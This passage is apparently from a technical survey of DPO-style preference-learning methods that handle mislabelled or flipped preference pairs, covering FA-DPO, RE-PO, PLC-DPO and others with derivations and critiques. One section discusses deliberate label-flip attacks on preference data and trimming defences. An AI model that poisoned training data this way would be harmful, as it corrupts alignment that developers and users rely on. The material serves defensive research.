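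$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Hölder}} = -(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(d)^{\gamma} + \gamma\,\sigma(d)^{1+\gamma}$$

Hölder-DPO's gradient weight is $\gamma(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(d)^{\gamma}\,(1-\sigma(d))^2$, which goes to zero as $\sigma(d)$ does. At the default $\gamma = 2$, the losses at $d$ and $-d$ add up to $-1$ for every $d$, so default Hölder-DPO is a symmetric loss.

Fujisawa and colleagues conclude that none of the earlier methods they examined, including Dr. DPO, is redescending. This seems inconsistent with Dr. DPO's gradient, in which the factor $\sigma(d)^{1/\beta'}$ also goes to zero unless the model contradicts the whole batch. The sigmoid loss and the corrected likelihood are redescending too. Hölder-DPO's estimate of how many labels are wrong is more distinctive than its redescending property.

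The estimate assumes that a well-trained model gives flipped labels a probability near zero. Those pairs then contribute almost nothing to the loss, as if the dataset had shrunk to a share $1-\varepsilon$ of its size. The method multiplies the model's predictions by a scale factor and solves for the value that fits best, which should be close to $1-\varepsilon$. The published formula simplifies to

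$$\hat\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{mean}(\sigma)\,\operatorname{mean}(\sigma^{\gamma})}{\operatorname{mean}(\sigma^{1+\gamma})}$$

where $\sigma$ stands for $\sigma(d)$ on each training pair. If the model gives every correct label a probability of 1 and every flip a probability of 0, all three averages equal $1-\varepsilon$ and the estimate is exact. The method then flags that share of the dataset, starting with the labels the model finds least probable.

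Real preferences are less clear-cut, and the formula returns zero only when the model is equally confident about every label. If there are no flips but the model gives half the labels a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.5, the estimate is 13% with $\gamma = 2$. Ordinary Bradley-Terry randomness also raises the estimate. If $p = 0.9$ on every pair and no labels are flipped, a perfectly calibrated model yields an estimate of 9%.

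The controlled tests made the method's task easier. In the test on film reviews, for example, Fujisawa and colleagues removed close pairs before adding flips. The estimated flip rate was accurate up to a true rate of 20% and then levelled off. At a true rate of 40%, the default setting gave an estimate of 24% and $\gamma = 6$ gave 41%, so the estimate also depends on a setting that users must choose without knowing the true rate.

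On HH-RLHF without added flips, the method estimated that about 25% of pairs were mislabelled, the highest share among three datasets. The audits described earlier suggest 11% to 16%. Variation in the model's confidence could account for some of the difference. The flagged examples suggest another cause. Many had prompts that a model should refuse, but both responses supplied the information. Such pairs may have no good response to prefer, which is a different fault from a flipped label.

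Removing the flagged pairs still improved the win rate of every loss in the comparison. DPO trained on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original data. The flagged pairs were evidently poor training data on the whole, whether or not their labels were flipped.

### Correct labels on difficult pairs

A correct label can also have a large negative margin, because the comparison is difficult or because the model has learned something false. A loss that depends only on the margin treats that label the same as a flipped one.

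| Loss | $\sigma(d) = 0.01$ | $0.1$ | $0.5$ | $0.9$ | $0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.98 | 1.80 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Sigmoid, or Dr. DPO with $\beta' = 1$ | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Dr. DPO with $\beta' = 0.5$ | 0.001 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| ROPO with $\alpha = 14$ | 0.28 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Hölder-DPO with $\gamma = 2$ | 0.002 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.002 |

*Gradient weight relative to a pair with a margin of zero. The columns give the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label.*

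Suppose a model has become 99% sure of the wrong response on 100 similar pairs, of which 90 have correct labels and 10 are flipped. Under the sigmoid loss, every label pushes with 4% of its initial strength, so the correct majority still fixes the mistake, but slowly. Under Dr. DPO with $\beta' = 0.5$, each flipped label pushes about 99 times as hard as each correct one, so the 10 flips outweigh the 90 correct labels and the model becomes surer of the wrong response. The same happens under Hölder-DPO when $\gamma$ is well above 2. Yet in the papers' own tests, lower $\beta'$ and higher $\gamma$ worked better when flips were common.

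DPO starts with every margin at zero, so a mistake of this kind has to develop during training. A preference for longer responses, learned from other pairs, could produce one.

Losing difficult pairs isn't always harmful. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, training on high-loss pairs from UltraFeedback lowered win rates. Zhu, Shi and colleagues, in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, likewise argue that ambiguous pairs can dominate DPO's gradient and harm generalisation when the reference policy is poorly aligned with human preferences. But a model that never learns from difficult pairs can't improve on them, so several papers propose ways to preserve some of those pairs' influence.

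Liang and colleagues keep part of the DPO loss in ROPO because, they argue, its strong weighting of contradicted pairs may help on clean data and its softer probabilities could avoid discrimination against minorities. ROPO's filter has no safeguard against such discrimination. In the Reddit test, about 40% of the pairs with the highest losses were not among the added flips.

*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps contradicted pairs in training but limits their influence. When a pair's loss is above the batch's 70th percentile, the method lowers it part of the way to that threshold, which shrinks the gradient without removing it. After the first 30% of training, the method also mixes in the reversed-label loss, as cDPO does, but only for a few pairs with the most negative margins. It limits the average amount of mixing across the batch to 30%.

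The delay matters because early margins are a poor guide to which labels are wrong. Liu and colleagues found that performance fell when they capped losses too strongly or allowed too much mixing. They attribute the drop to lost signal from hard and nearly tied pairs. The result is consistent with the objection, although changing the settings for a whole batch doesn't show which pairs were responsible.

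A low margin can mean either a useful hard example or an unreliable label, so *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) weights pairs using a signal other than the margin itself. Its method, GAPO, temporarily moves the model's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the batch's average margin fastest, then measures how far each pair's margin falls. Pairs with a large fall, called the Anchor Gap, get less weight, so a hard pair can keep its influence if its margin is stable.

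GAPO's weights separate flipped pairs from the others only weakly. In a run with 20% random flips, flipped pairs had 16.9% less weight than the others on average by the end of the first epoch. Among the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, only 30.1% were flips. The paper's theory explains what the Anchor Gap measures but does not prove that flips have larger gaps. The extra computation also makes each training step take about twice as long as in SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model.

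### Deliberate flips

Someone who tampers with a dataset can choose which labels to flip, so guarantees for random flips no longer apply. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) limit the possible damage without trying to identify the flipped labels.

Their theory covers log-linear policies, in which training adjusts weights on fixed features. A correct label pushes these weights with strength $1-\sigma(d)$, and the reversed label pushes them the opposite way with strength $\sigma(d)$. The two strengths add up to 1, so reversing a label changes the pair's gradient by a fixed amount, $\beta$ times the difference between the two responses' features. The size of that change is the same whichever response the label favours, and a defender can compute it before training.

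Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the largest possible impact, where $K$ is an upper limit on the number of altered labels. Soft-Trim-K keeps them with reduced weights. If $\delta$ is the largest impact left among $N$ pairs after hard trimming, any attack within the limit can shift the average gradient by at most

$$\frac{K\,\delta}{N-K}$$

in addition to the shift that comes from losing clean pairs. At $K = 0.3N$, the strongest level in the main experiments, the attack's share of this bound is lower than the worst case without trimming only if $\delta$ is less than 70% of the average impact of the removed pairs. Trimming thus pays off when a minority of pairs could do unusually large damage. In the experiments it helped most when the flips fell on exactly those pairs, and much less against a targeted attack that spread them differently.

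Trim-K removes the pairs whose responses differ most in their features, which may be among the most informative. It doesn't use margins, so it doesn't single out pairs that are difficult for the model. The defender also has to choose $K$ without knowing how many labels were altered. Yang and colleagues note that the guarantee no longer holds if $K$ is too low, and that raising it too far discards more clean data.

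## How can the flip probability depend on the pair?

Corrections that assume one flip rate go wrong when some pairs are much easier to mislabel than others. In an earlier example, the true preference was $p = 0.9$ on every pair, but flips affected 5% of labels in one half of the data and 35% in the other. If a model can fit the two halves separately and is trained with the corrected likelihood at the average rate of 20%, its margin grows without limit on the first half and settles at 0.85 on the second, although the correct margin is 2.20 on both.

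Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), which Xu and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, estimates a flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair while training the policy. A small logistic model predicts $\varepsilon_x$ from features of the two responses, and the policy's loss uses that prediction.

### The loss and its gradient

FA-DPO assumes the two steps behind the flip equation, a Bradley-Terry preference and then a possible flip. Its loss is the corrected likelihood with a separate flip probability for each pair:

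$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA-DPO}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(d) + \varepsilon_x\,\sigma(-d)\big]$$

The same loss can train a reward model or a DPO policy.

The gradient follows in two steps. The slope of $\sigma(d)$ is $\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))$, so the bracket grows with $d$ at the rate $(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))$. Dividing by the bracket itself gives the weight with which a pair raises its own margin:

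$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(d)}{\varepsilon_x + (1-2\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(d)}\;\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

The last factor is DPO's weight, and the fraction in front adjusts it for possible flips.

| Flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ | $\sigma(d) = 0.1$ | $\sigma(d) = 0.5$ | $\sigma(d) = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
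| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.21 |

*Gradient weights under FA-DPO. The columns give the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label.*

Even a 5% flip probability cuts the weight of a strongly contradicted label from 0.90 to 0.58. At 50%, the label carries no information and the pair has no effect on training. Above 50%, the weight is negative, so the update lowers the margin and trains the policy towards the reversed label. The corrected likelihood never gives a pair negative weight when it uses a single flip rate below 50%.

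The reversal is weak when the policy already disagrees with the label, because little remains to correct. It is stronger when the policy agrees with the label, so a mistaken flip model can train the policy away from a correct preference. Xu and colleagues point out that the weight approaches zero when the policy is confident in a label that a high $\varepsilon_x$ marks as probably flipped. But this protects the policy only at very high confidence. At $\varepsilon_x = 0.8$, the weight is still −0.21 when the policy gives the label 90% probability, and it shrinks to −0.03 only at 99%.

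### What the flip model looks at

The flip probability is a logistic regression on a vector of features $h$, with weights $\omega$ and an intercept $\omega_0$:

$$\varepsilon_x = \sigma\big(\omega^\top h + \omega_0\big)$$

There are six features, in three groups.

| Group | Average of the two responses | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| Length | mean length | gap in length |
| Perplexity | mean log-probability under the policy | gap in log-probability |
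| Reward margin | mean implicit reward | gap in implicit reward, the size of $d$ |

Long responses take more effort to compare, and text to which a language model assigns low probability tends to be harder for people to read. The size of the margin indicates how clearly the policy distinguishes the two responses. For example, with an intercept of −3, a weight of 0.4 per 100 tokens of average length, and all other weights set to zero, a pair averaging 100 tokens has $\varepsilon_x = 0.07$, and a pair averaging 500 tokens has $\varepsilon_x = 0.27$.

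The groups overlap because the perplexity features also partly measure length. Perplexity is normally computed from the average log-probability per token, but the published formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, which falls with every token added. If each token has a probability of one half, the log-probability is −69 for 100 tokens and −347 for 500. The margin features are uninformative at the start of DPO training, because they are zero for every pair while the policy still equals its reference.

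### Learning the policy and the flip model together

Training begins with ordinary DPO on the noisy labels, as a warm-up for the policy. The algorithm then repeats a cycle:

1. Draw a batch of preference pairs.
2. Hold the policy fixed and take several gradient steps on the flip model, using the FA-DPO loss.
3. Hold the flip model fixed and take several gradient steps on the policy, using the same loss.

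Xu and colleagues tried 20 or 50 batches for each half of the cycle. The flip model's inputs are computed from the response lengths and from log-probabilities that training already computes, and training makes only one pass over the data, so the method takes about as much compute as DPO.

The flip model has to be updated before the policy. If its weights start at zero, it assigns every pair $\varepsilon_x = 0.5$, and the policy receives no gradient.

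In step 2, raising $\varepsilon_x$ lowers the loss on labels that the policy contradicts and raises it on labels that the policy agrees with. Take the running example of 100 labels, 74 for the higher-reward response and 26 against it, and suppose that the policy gives that response its true probability of 0.9. The two pulls on $\varepsilon_x$ balance at 0.2, the correct value. But if the warm-up has run long enough for the policy to match the noisy labels, it gives the response a probability of 0.74, and the pulls balance at zero. In general, for a group of similar pairs on which the policy gives the favoured response probability $p$ and a share $q$ of labels agree, the best-fitting value is

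$$\hat\varepsilon_x = \frac{p - q}{2p - 1}$$

or zero if $q$ exceeds $p$. The flip model therefore finds flips only where the policy is more confident than the labels justify.

That extra confidence has to come from other pairs. In the example with flip probabilities of 0.05 and 0.35, the labels agree with the better response 86% of the time in one half and 62% in the other. Suppose the policy cannot distinguish the halves, so the warm-up leaves its confidence at 0.74 on both, but the flip model can, perhaps by length. The flip model puts $\varepsilon_x$ near zero in the cleaner half and at 0.25 in the noisier one. The cleaner half then raises the policy's confidence, which makes more labels in the noisier half look like flips. This repeats until the policy's confidence reaches 0.86 and the flip probabilities are 0 and 0.33. The margin has then risen from 1.05 to 1.82, most of the way to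 the true 2.20.

It stops there because the labels provide no further information. The true values, $p = 0.9$ with flip probabilities of 0.05 and 0.35, fit the labels exactly as well. And if the policy can distinguish the halves, it can learn 0.86 on one and 0.62 on the other, with no differences left for the flip model to account for. FA-DPO works best when the flip model uses information that the policy doesn't, which is hard to arrange when the policy is a large language model reading the same text.

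The loss also stays the same if you reverse all the policy's preferences and replace each $\varepsilon_x$ with $1-\varepsilon_x$. A policy that prefers all the wrong responses, paired with a flip model that calls most labels flipped, therefore fits the data as well as the correct policy and flip model do. Warming up with DPO on mostly correct labels starts the policy closer to the correct solution, which may be why the warm-up matters so much in practice. On HH_Golden, a version of HH-RLHF with a wider gap between chosen and rejected responses, Xu and colleagues measured preference accuracy of 77% to 85% without the warm-up and 97% to 99% with it, at 20% flips.

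### What the two theorems cover

The paper's first theorem establishes consistency, meaning that the policy that minimises the FA-DPO loss on flipped labels also minimises the DPO loss on clean labels. The proof applies Patrini and colleagues' result on forward correction. It assumes that every $\varepsilon_x$ is known and different from 0.5, and that the model can give any pair any margin. Given unlimited data, the conclusion then follows almost directly from the flip equation, since each $q$ corresponds to exactly one $p$ once $\varepsilon_x$ is fixed. The theorem doesn't cover cases where the flip model is wrong.

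According to the second theorem, the flip model converges quickly, with each gradient step shrinking the squared distance to the correct weights by at least a constant factor. This theorem reverses the earlier assumption and requires the policy to already give every pair its true preference probability. It also requires the features to vary enough to distinguish their weights, and the margin features don't vary enough before the warm-up.

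The proof also requires true preferences to stay a fixed distance away from one half, because a label from an evenly balanced pair has the same distribution whether or not it was flipped. Pairs near one half also provide little information about the flip probability. At a flip probability of 0.2, one label on a pair with $p = 0.9$ carries about 20 times as much statistical information about $\varepsilon_x$ as one on a pair with $p = 0.6$. This is awkward for a model of annotation mistakes, since labels are least reliable on close pairs.

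Xu and colleagues also describe fitting the flip model as convex logistic regression, which would guarantee reaching a single best answer from any starting point. The loss is convex only if preferences are certain. When $p = 0.9$ for the recorded label, the loss stays between 0.11 and 2.30 whatever the flip weights are, and a convex function cannot stay between fixed limits unless it is constant. In their proof, they claim the necessary curvature only near the solution, so the guarantee also needs a good starting point.

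Each theorem thus assumes what the other half of the algorithm is meant to learn. Neither theorem covers learning both together, and the warm-up on noisy labels doesn't provide the true preferences or the true flip probabilities.

A joint guarantee is possible under a different noise model. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) multiply the reward gap by the annotator's "rationality", a number that depends on characteristics such as age or education. A value of 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model, a value near zero gives random answers, and a negative value describes someone who tends to pick the worse response. They alternate gradient steps on the reward and the rationality function, much as FA-DPO does, and prove that the squared error of both shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ once training has run long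 enough.

The proof requires both functions to be linear in fixed features and training to start near the true weights. Part of the rationality function must also be known in advance, because otherwise doubling everyone's rationality and halving every reward would fit the labels equally well. Finally, the two sets of weights must interact only weakly, which is plausible when annotators' characteristics are unrelated to the responses they see. FA-DPO computes its six flip features from the same responses that the policy scores, and four of them from the policy's own probabilities, so the proof can't be applied to it directly.

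### The length example

All six features stay the same when the two responses are swapped. Xu and colleagues designed them this way because a noisy label makes the recorded order unreliable. This symmetry also means that the length features cannot capture a bias towards longer answers.

In the earlier length example, annotators preferred the better response 90% of the time. No labels flipped when that response was longer, and 40% flipped when it was shorter. The average length and the gap in length are identical in the two halves, so a flip model that sees only length has to give them the same $\varepsilon_x$. The overall rate of 0.2 does not fit, because it would cap agreement at 80% and the labels in the first half agree 90% of the time. Any value from 0 to 0.1 can fit both halves perfectly, but none of them removes the bias:

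| Shared $\varepsilon_x$ | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 | 0.94 |
| 0.05 | 1.60 | 1.24 |
| Correct answer (flips of 0 and 0.4) | 2.20 | 0 |

The correction stretches both weights, and length even gains slightly on quality.

The margin feature could reveal the bias indirectly. A policy with weights of 1.26 and 0.94 has a margin of 2.20 when the better response is longer and 0.32 when it is shorter, so the flip model could use the size of the margin to assign the correct flip probabilities of 0 and 0.4. However, the biased policy already fits the labels, so training does not move the flip model toward those probabilities. The difference in margins would also disappear as the policy improved, because an unbiased policy has a margin of 2.20 in both halves.

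The gap in log-probability might last longer. Extra length lowers a response's log-probability, while training on quality raises it. The two effects partly cancel when the better response is longer and add up when it is shorter. Xu and colleagues' tests with simulated flips don't show whether either clue helps, because the flip model in those tests used only the length features.

### Two rates for directional flips

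To represent a directional bias, the flip equation needs two probabilities per pair. Let $p$ be the chance that the annotator truly prefers response $a$ to response $b$. If a true preference for $a$ flips with probability $\varepsilon_x^a$ and one for $b$ with probability $\varepsilon_x^b$, the chance that the recorded label favours $a$ is

$$q = (1-\varepsilon_x^a)\,p + \varepsilon_x^b\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q - \varepsilon_x^b}{1 - \varepsilon_x^a - \varepsilon_x^b}$$

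Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derived the same equation for ordinary two-class labels. They require the two flip probabilities to sum to less than 1, since otherwise some labels would carry no information. FA-DPO is the special case where the two are equal.

A difference between the two flip probabilities can change which response the labels favour, as well as the size of the margins. Menon and colleagues prove that when the two probabilities are equal and below one half, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the clean labels. For preference pairs, this means that training on enough data preserves the order of the two responses even without a correction. This guarantee does not hold when the probabilities are unequal. Suppose 45% of people truly prefer the longer response, and flips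 affect 5% of those preferences and 25% of the preferences for the shorter one. The labels then favour the longer response 56.5% of the time, even though most people prefer the shorter one and both flip probabilities are well below one half.

With two flip probabilities, the loss can also weight labels differently according to the response they favour. If true preferences for the shorter response flip 40% of the time and those for the longer one never do, a label for the shorter response must be genuine. It keeps DPO's full weight of 0.90 when the policy gives it a probability of 0.1. A label for the longer response at the same probability gets a weight of 0.12, since it may well be a flip. A single flip rate of 0.2 would give both labels a weight of 0.21.

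A logistic model could make the flip probability depend on the pair through one signed feature, such as the length of the truly preferred response minus the length of the other. *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (2017) similarly simulates errors in two-class data, using a separate function of the features for each true label and setting an upper limit on each function.

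Estimating the two rates is the harder problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several earlier studies showing that annotators tend to select the longer response across different ways of collecting preferences. A reward that values length and a flip model that penalises brevity explain this equally well, and with a signed length feature, either could account for the same labels.

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by adding a small set of trusted labels. The method works on single responses that people mark as good or bad, for example with a like button, rather than on pairs. A network predicts two flip probabilities for each response, one for each possible true label. Inverting the two-rate equation then turns each noisy label into an estimate of the true one. With flip probabilities of 0.1 for good responses and 0.2 for bad ones, a "good" label becomes 1.14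 and a "bad" one becomes −0.29. Neither value is a valid probability, but the estimates are right on average.

CleanRM trains the network to make these estimates, together with the content of the responses, as similar as possible to the trusted set. It measures similarity by optimal transport, the smallest total distance needed to move one collection of points onto another, where two points are farther apart if their responses or labels differ more. CleanRM then trains the reward model on a two-rate version of the debiased loss, which equals rDPO's when the rates are equal.

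Pan and colleagues prove that the estimated flip probabilities converge to the true ones, but they assume that the recovered labels already match the true preferences for each input. The training objective encourages this match but does not guarantee it. Their account of noise is also debatable. In one example, one response offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, and they treat annotators who choose sympathy as deviating from a true preference for practical help.

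Their reason for collecting trusted labels is sound, though. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) shows that without clean samples or strong assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee an error below a constant multiple of the average noise rate. Fitting the noisy labels directly already achieves the best possible guarantee. FA-DPO uses no clean labels, so any advantage it has must come from its assumptions that flips are equally likely in both directions, that their probability depends logistically on six features, and that the policy's confidence carries over from cleaner pairs to noisier ones.

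### Other models of pair-dependent noise

Flip models closely related to FA-DPO's also appear in research on agents that learn from comparisons of behaviour. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, use the same equation for simulated robots, but they choose the flip probabilities themselves to test existing methods. In one version, flips become more likely as two movement sequences become more similar. Another version flips the labels on which the reward model being trained is least certain, so the affected pairs depend on that model. A hybrid version combines the two.

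Another version is meant for movements that look unstable because the joints exert very different forces. Li and colleagues assume that flip probabilities don't depend on the order of the two sequences, but in their formula for this version, swapping the sequences changes the flip probability from $N$ to $1-N$. The formula isn't a useful model of directional bias either, because the order in which a dataset lists two sequences doesn't indicate which one is better.

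Im and Li make labels less reliable on close pairs without a separate flipping step. They divide the true reward gap by a constant before applying the sigmoid. If the constant is 2, a pair with a gap of 2.2 gets the correct label 75% of the time, and a pair with a gap of 10 gets it more than 99% of the time. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* uses the same method in its simulation. Unlike a fixed flip rate, this method doesn't cap how often labels can agree with the true rewards.

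Dividing every gap by 2 is the same as halving every reward, so an ordinary reward model trained on enough such labels learns the right order for all responses, including those that annotators never compared. But flips can reverse that order, as in the earlier example with four responses. A test that only adds errors to close pairs in this way is therefore easier than one with real flips.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* instead simulates biased flips by making the flip probability depend on the signed value of a feature unrelated to the true preference. Each additional standard deviation of that feature makes a pair about seven times as likely to be flipped.

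A method can also allow for pair-dependent errors without modelling them. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose SelectiveRM, which matches a chosen share of the labels to the reward model's predictions on similar responses and leaves the rest unmatched. Labels that conflict with those on similar responses tend to be left out. The user has to choose the share, and a good choice may vary widely between datasets, since an automatic error detector flagged 1.4% of the labels in one preference dataset and 48% in another.

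| Noise model | What the chance of an error depends on | Equal in both directions? | Source of the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | length, log-probability and margin of the pair | yes | training, together with the policy |
| Li and colleagues | similarity, physical features or model uncertainty | yes, by assumption | the experimenter |
| Im and Li | true reward gap | yes | the experimenter |
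| Liu and colleagues | annotator's characteristics and reward gap | yes | training, together with the reward |
| Nishimori and colleagues | whether the better response comes first | no | not needed, because shuffling averages the rates |
| Pan and colleagues (CleanRM) | content of a single response | no | a small set of trusted labels |

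## How can training estimate the reliability of each label?

FA-DPO fits a regression that predicts flips from six features of each pair. Other methods skip the regression and estimate each label's reliability directly from how strongly the policy agrees or disagrees with it. They then reduce the influence of labels that seem wrong. Because these estimates come from the policy being trained, they can reinforce its errors.

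### Earlier methods

Xi Chen and colleagues introduced Crowd-BT in 2013, in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, to rank items from comparisons made by many online workers. Crowd-BT estimates the items' scores together with each worker's reliability $\eta$, the chance that a label from that worker records the true preference. Luo and colleagues point out that its likelihood is the corrected likelihood with a separate flip rate, $\varepsilon = 1-\eta$, for each worker. Labels from workers who often contradict the estimated ranking count for less, and labels from a worker whose reliability is below one half count in the opposite direction.

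Perplexity, which is low when a model assigns text high probability, is another signal of a label's reliability. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, subtract the rejected response's perplexity from the chosen one's and treat a large positive difference as a sign of a flip. They first train a separate model on a small set of trusted pairs, so that it tends to give better responses lower perplexity. They then select the pairs with the most extreme differences, reverse the suspicious labels among them, and train the model further on these pairs. Finally, they use the model to correct the whole dataset before ordinary preference training. Li, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Aligner, Diagnose Thyself*, object that a single measure misses some problems, such as invented facts in fluent text.

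R3M adds a shift $\delta$ to each pair's margin $d$, so that the modelled probability of the label becomes $\sigma(d+\delta)$. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, penalise each shift by $\lambda|\delta|$, which makes the best shift $\delta = \max\{\log(1/\lambda - 1) - d,\ 0\}$. With $\lambda = 0.3$, every pair with a margin below 0.85 gets a shift that raises the total to 0.85, where the gradient weight is 0.3. R3M therefore amounts to DPO with a cap of $\lambda$ on the gradient weight. A flipped label still keeps a weight of $\lambda$ however strongly the model disagrees with it. Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned reward can be as accurate as on clean data if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset, a condition that excludes a constant flip rate. Their theorem also sets the penalty so high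 that every fitted shift is zero, so the result applies equally to ordinary training.

### RE-PO: a reliability for each annotator

RE-PO brings Crowd-BT's approach to language models. It uses expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit a model when some of the relevant information is hidden. Here the hidden information is whether each label is correct. Every annotator starts with a reliability $\eta$, set to 0.9 in the main experiments, and training repeats three steps for each batch:

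1. Compute $t$, the probability that a label is correct, from the policy's current prediction and the annotator's reliability:
$$t = \frac{\eta\,\sigma(d)}{\eta\,\sigma(d) + (1-\eta)\,\sigma(-d)}$$
2. Hold $t$ fixed and update the policy on a loss that counts the label partly as recorded and partly as reversed:
$$-\big[\,t\log\sigma(d) + (1-t)\log\sigma(-d)\,\big]$$
3. Move each annotator's $\eta$ a tenth of the way towards the average $t$ of that annotator's labels in the batch.

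The second step resembles label smoothing with a different amount of smoothing for each pair. Its gradient weight is $t - \sigma(d)$, the same as for the corrected likelihood with $\varepsilon = 1-\eta$. With the DPO loss, RE-PO therefore makes the same policy update as UDPO, apart from scale. RE-PO's contribution is the third step, which estimates the flip rate so that the user doesn't have to supply it.

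As with the corrected likelihood, the gradient weight in RE-PO is never negative while $\eta$ is above one half. RE-PO therefore trains against a label only when it estimates that the annotator is wrong more often than right. A low $t$ alone does not flip the direction of training on a pair, although *RE-PO* states that it does.

The paper proves that the third step converges to each annotator's true reliability if the policy already gives every pair its true preference probability. A policy in training doesn't meet this condition, and the labels alone may not be enough to determine the reliability. For example, the true values for the 100 labels that split 74 to 26 are $p = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.8$. If $\eta$ starts at 0.9, the policy can fit the labels with a probability of 0.8, since $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. The average $t$ is then 0.9, so $\eta$ stays at 0.9. If $\eta$ starts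 at 0.8, the policy instead reaches the correct probability of 0.9. With only one kind of pair, choosing the starting $\eta$ therefore amounts to assuming a flip rate.

The starting value also affected results in practice. A Mistral model with seven billion parameters had a length-adjusted win rate of 35.5% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark when trained with a starting value of 0.9, compared with about 31% for 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99. The unadjusted win rate varied by less than two percentage points, so the evidence for 0.9 is not strong.

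Data from several annotators are more informative because the policy doesn't take the annotator's identity as input. Suppose that on similar pairs, one annotator chooses the better response 86% of the time and another chooses it 62% of the time. The flip equation then requires $2\eta - 1$ to be three times as large for the first annotator as for the second. This determines their relative reliability, but not how reliable either one is.

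RE-PO's estimates for the 227 annotators in MultiPref fit this account. Most were close to 1, but some were much lower. A higher starting value moved the main group closer to 1 but left the low estimates in place. Some annotators with low estimates may have unusual tastes, since Zhang and colleagues traced most disagreement in MultiPref to taste. A more controlled test added random flips to UltraFeedback and used GPT-4o's labels to define the true reliability. RE-PO's estimates followed it closely for both one and two simulated annotators. The main UltraFeedback experiments had no annotator records, so they used one reliability for the whole dataset.

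RE-PO also works with other preference losses. It computes the loss on the recorded label and on the reversed one, then passes the difference through a sigmoid to get a probability. This can change the original method considerably. IPO, for example, is a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss to keep the log-ratio gap $h$ near a fixed target. The difference between its two losses is $2h/\beta$, so the RE-PO version uses a logistic loss like DPO's and no longer has that target.

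### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

RE-PO has no category for pairs in which neither response is better. PLC-DPO, which Cho and colleagues published in August 2026, adds one. It also estimates reliability pair by pair and needs no annotator records:

1. Standardise the margin. Subtract a running average of recent margins from $d$ and divide by their running standard deviation to get $z$.
2. Score three states. The score is $z/\tau_{\text{dir}}$ for clean, $-z/\tau_{\text{dir}}$ for flipped and $-|z|/\tau_{\text{tie}}$ for tied, plus a constant for each state. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one.
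3. Combine three losses with these weights. The clean state uses the DPO loss $-\log\sigma(d)$, the flipped state uses $-\log\sigma(-d)$, and the tied state uses $\log(1+e^{|d|})$, which pulls the margin towards zero.
4. Mix the result with the plain DPO loss. The corrected loss gets more influence when one state clearly dominates and none when the three weights are equal.

The fourth step includes the confidence gate. The first 7% of training is a warm-up that uses DPO alone. After that, the corrected loss can replace up to 85% of the DPO loss. Cho and colleagues offer three sets of values, and the figures here come from the set they call aggressive, which they used for their main results.

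Subtracting the average margin can make a label look flipped even when the policy agrees with it. Suppose margins average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. A pair with a positive margin of $d = 0.3$ then has $z = -0.7$, which counts as evidence of a flip. If the three constants are equal, the default settings ($\tau_{\text{dir}} = 0.55$, $\tau_{\text{tie}} = 1.15$) give the flipped state a weight of 0.81. At full correction strength, the update lowers the pair's margin, which trains the policy away from a label it agreed with.

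PLC-DPO treats many more labels as flipped than the researchers flipped. In one test on a 7-billion-parameter model, "flipped" was the leading state for 26% of pairs when they had reversed 5% of the labels, and for 50% when they had reversed 30%. Errors already in the UltraFeedback dataset are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

With equal constants, the tied state can never score higher than both the clean and flipped states. Its score peaks at $z = 0$, where the clean and flipped scores are also zero. As $z$ moves away from zero, one of those two rises while the tied score falls. Cho and colleagues tested the tied state on a dataset in which 30% of the pairs had equal quality scores. The average tied weight was 0.094 on those pairs and 0.084 on the rest. The flipped weight separated the two groups better, at 0.194 against 0.127.

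### RW-DPO: a weight for each label

RW-DPO, published by Luo and colleagues in October 2026, leaves most labels unchanged. It gives each label a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the probability that the label records the true preference, so $w = 1-\varepsilon_x$, where $\varepsilon_x$ is the probability that the label is flipped. The policy's loss is the same as FA-DPO's, so a weight below 0.5 reverses the label's effect.

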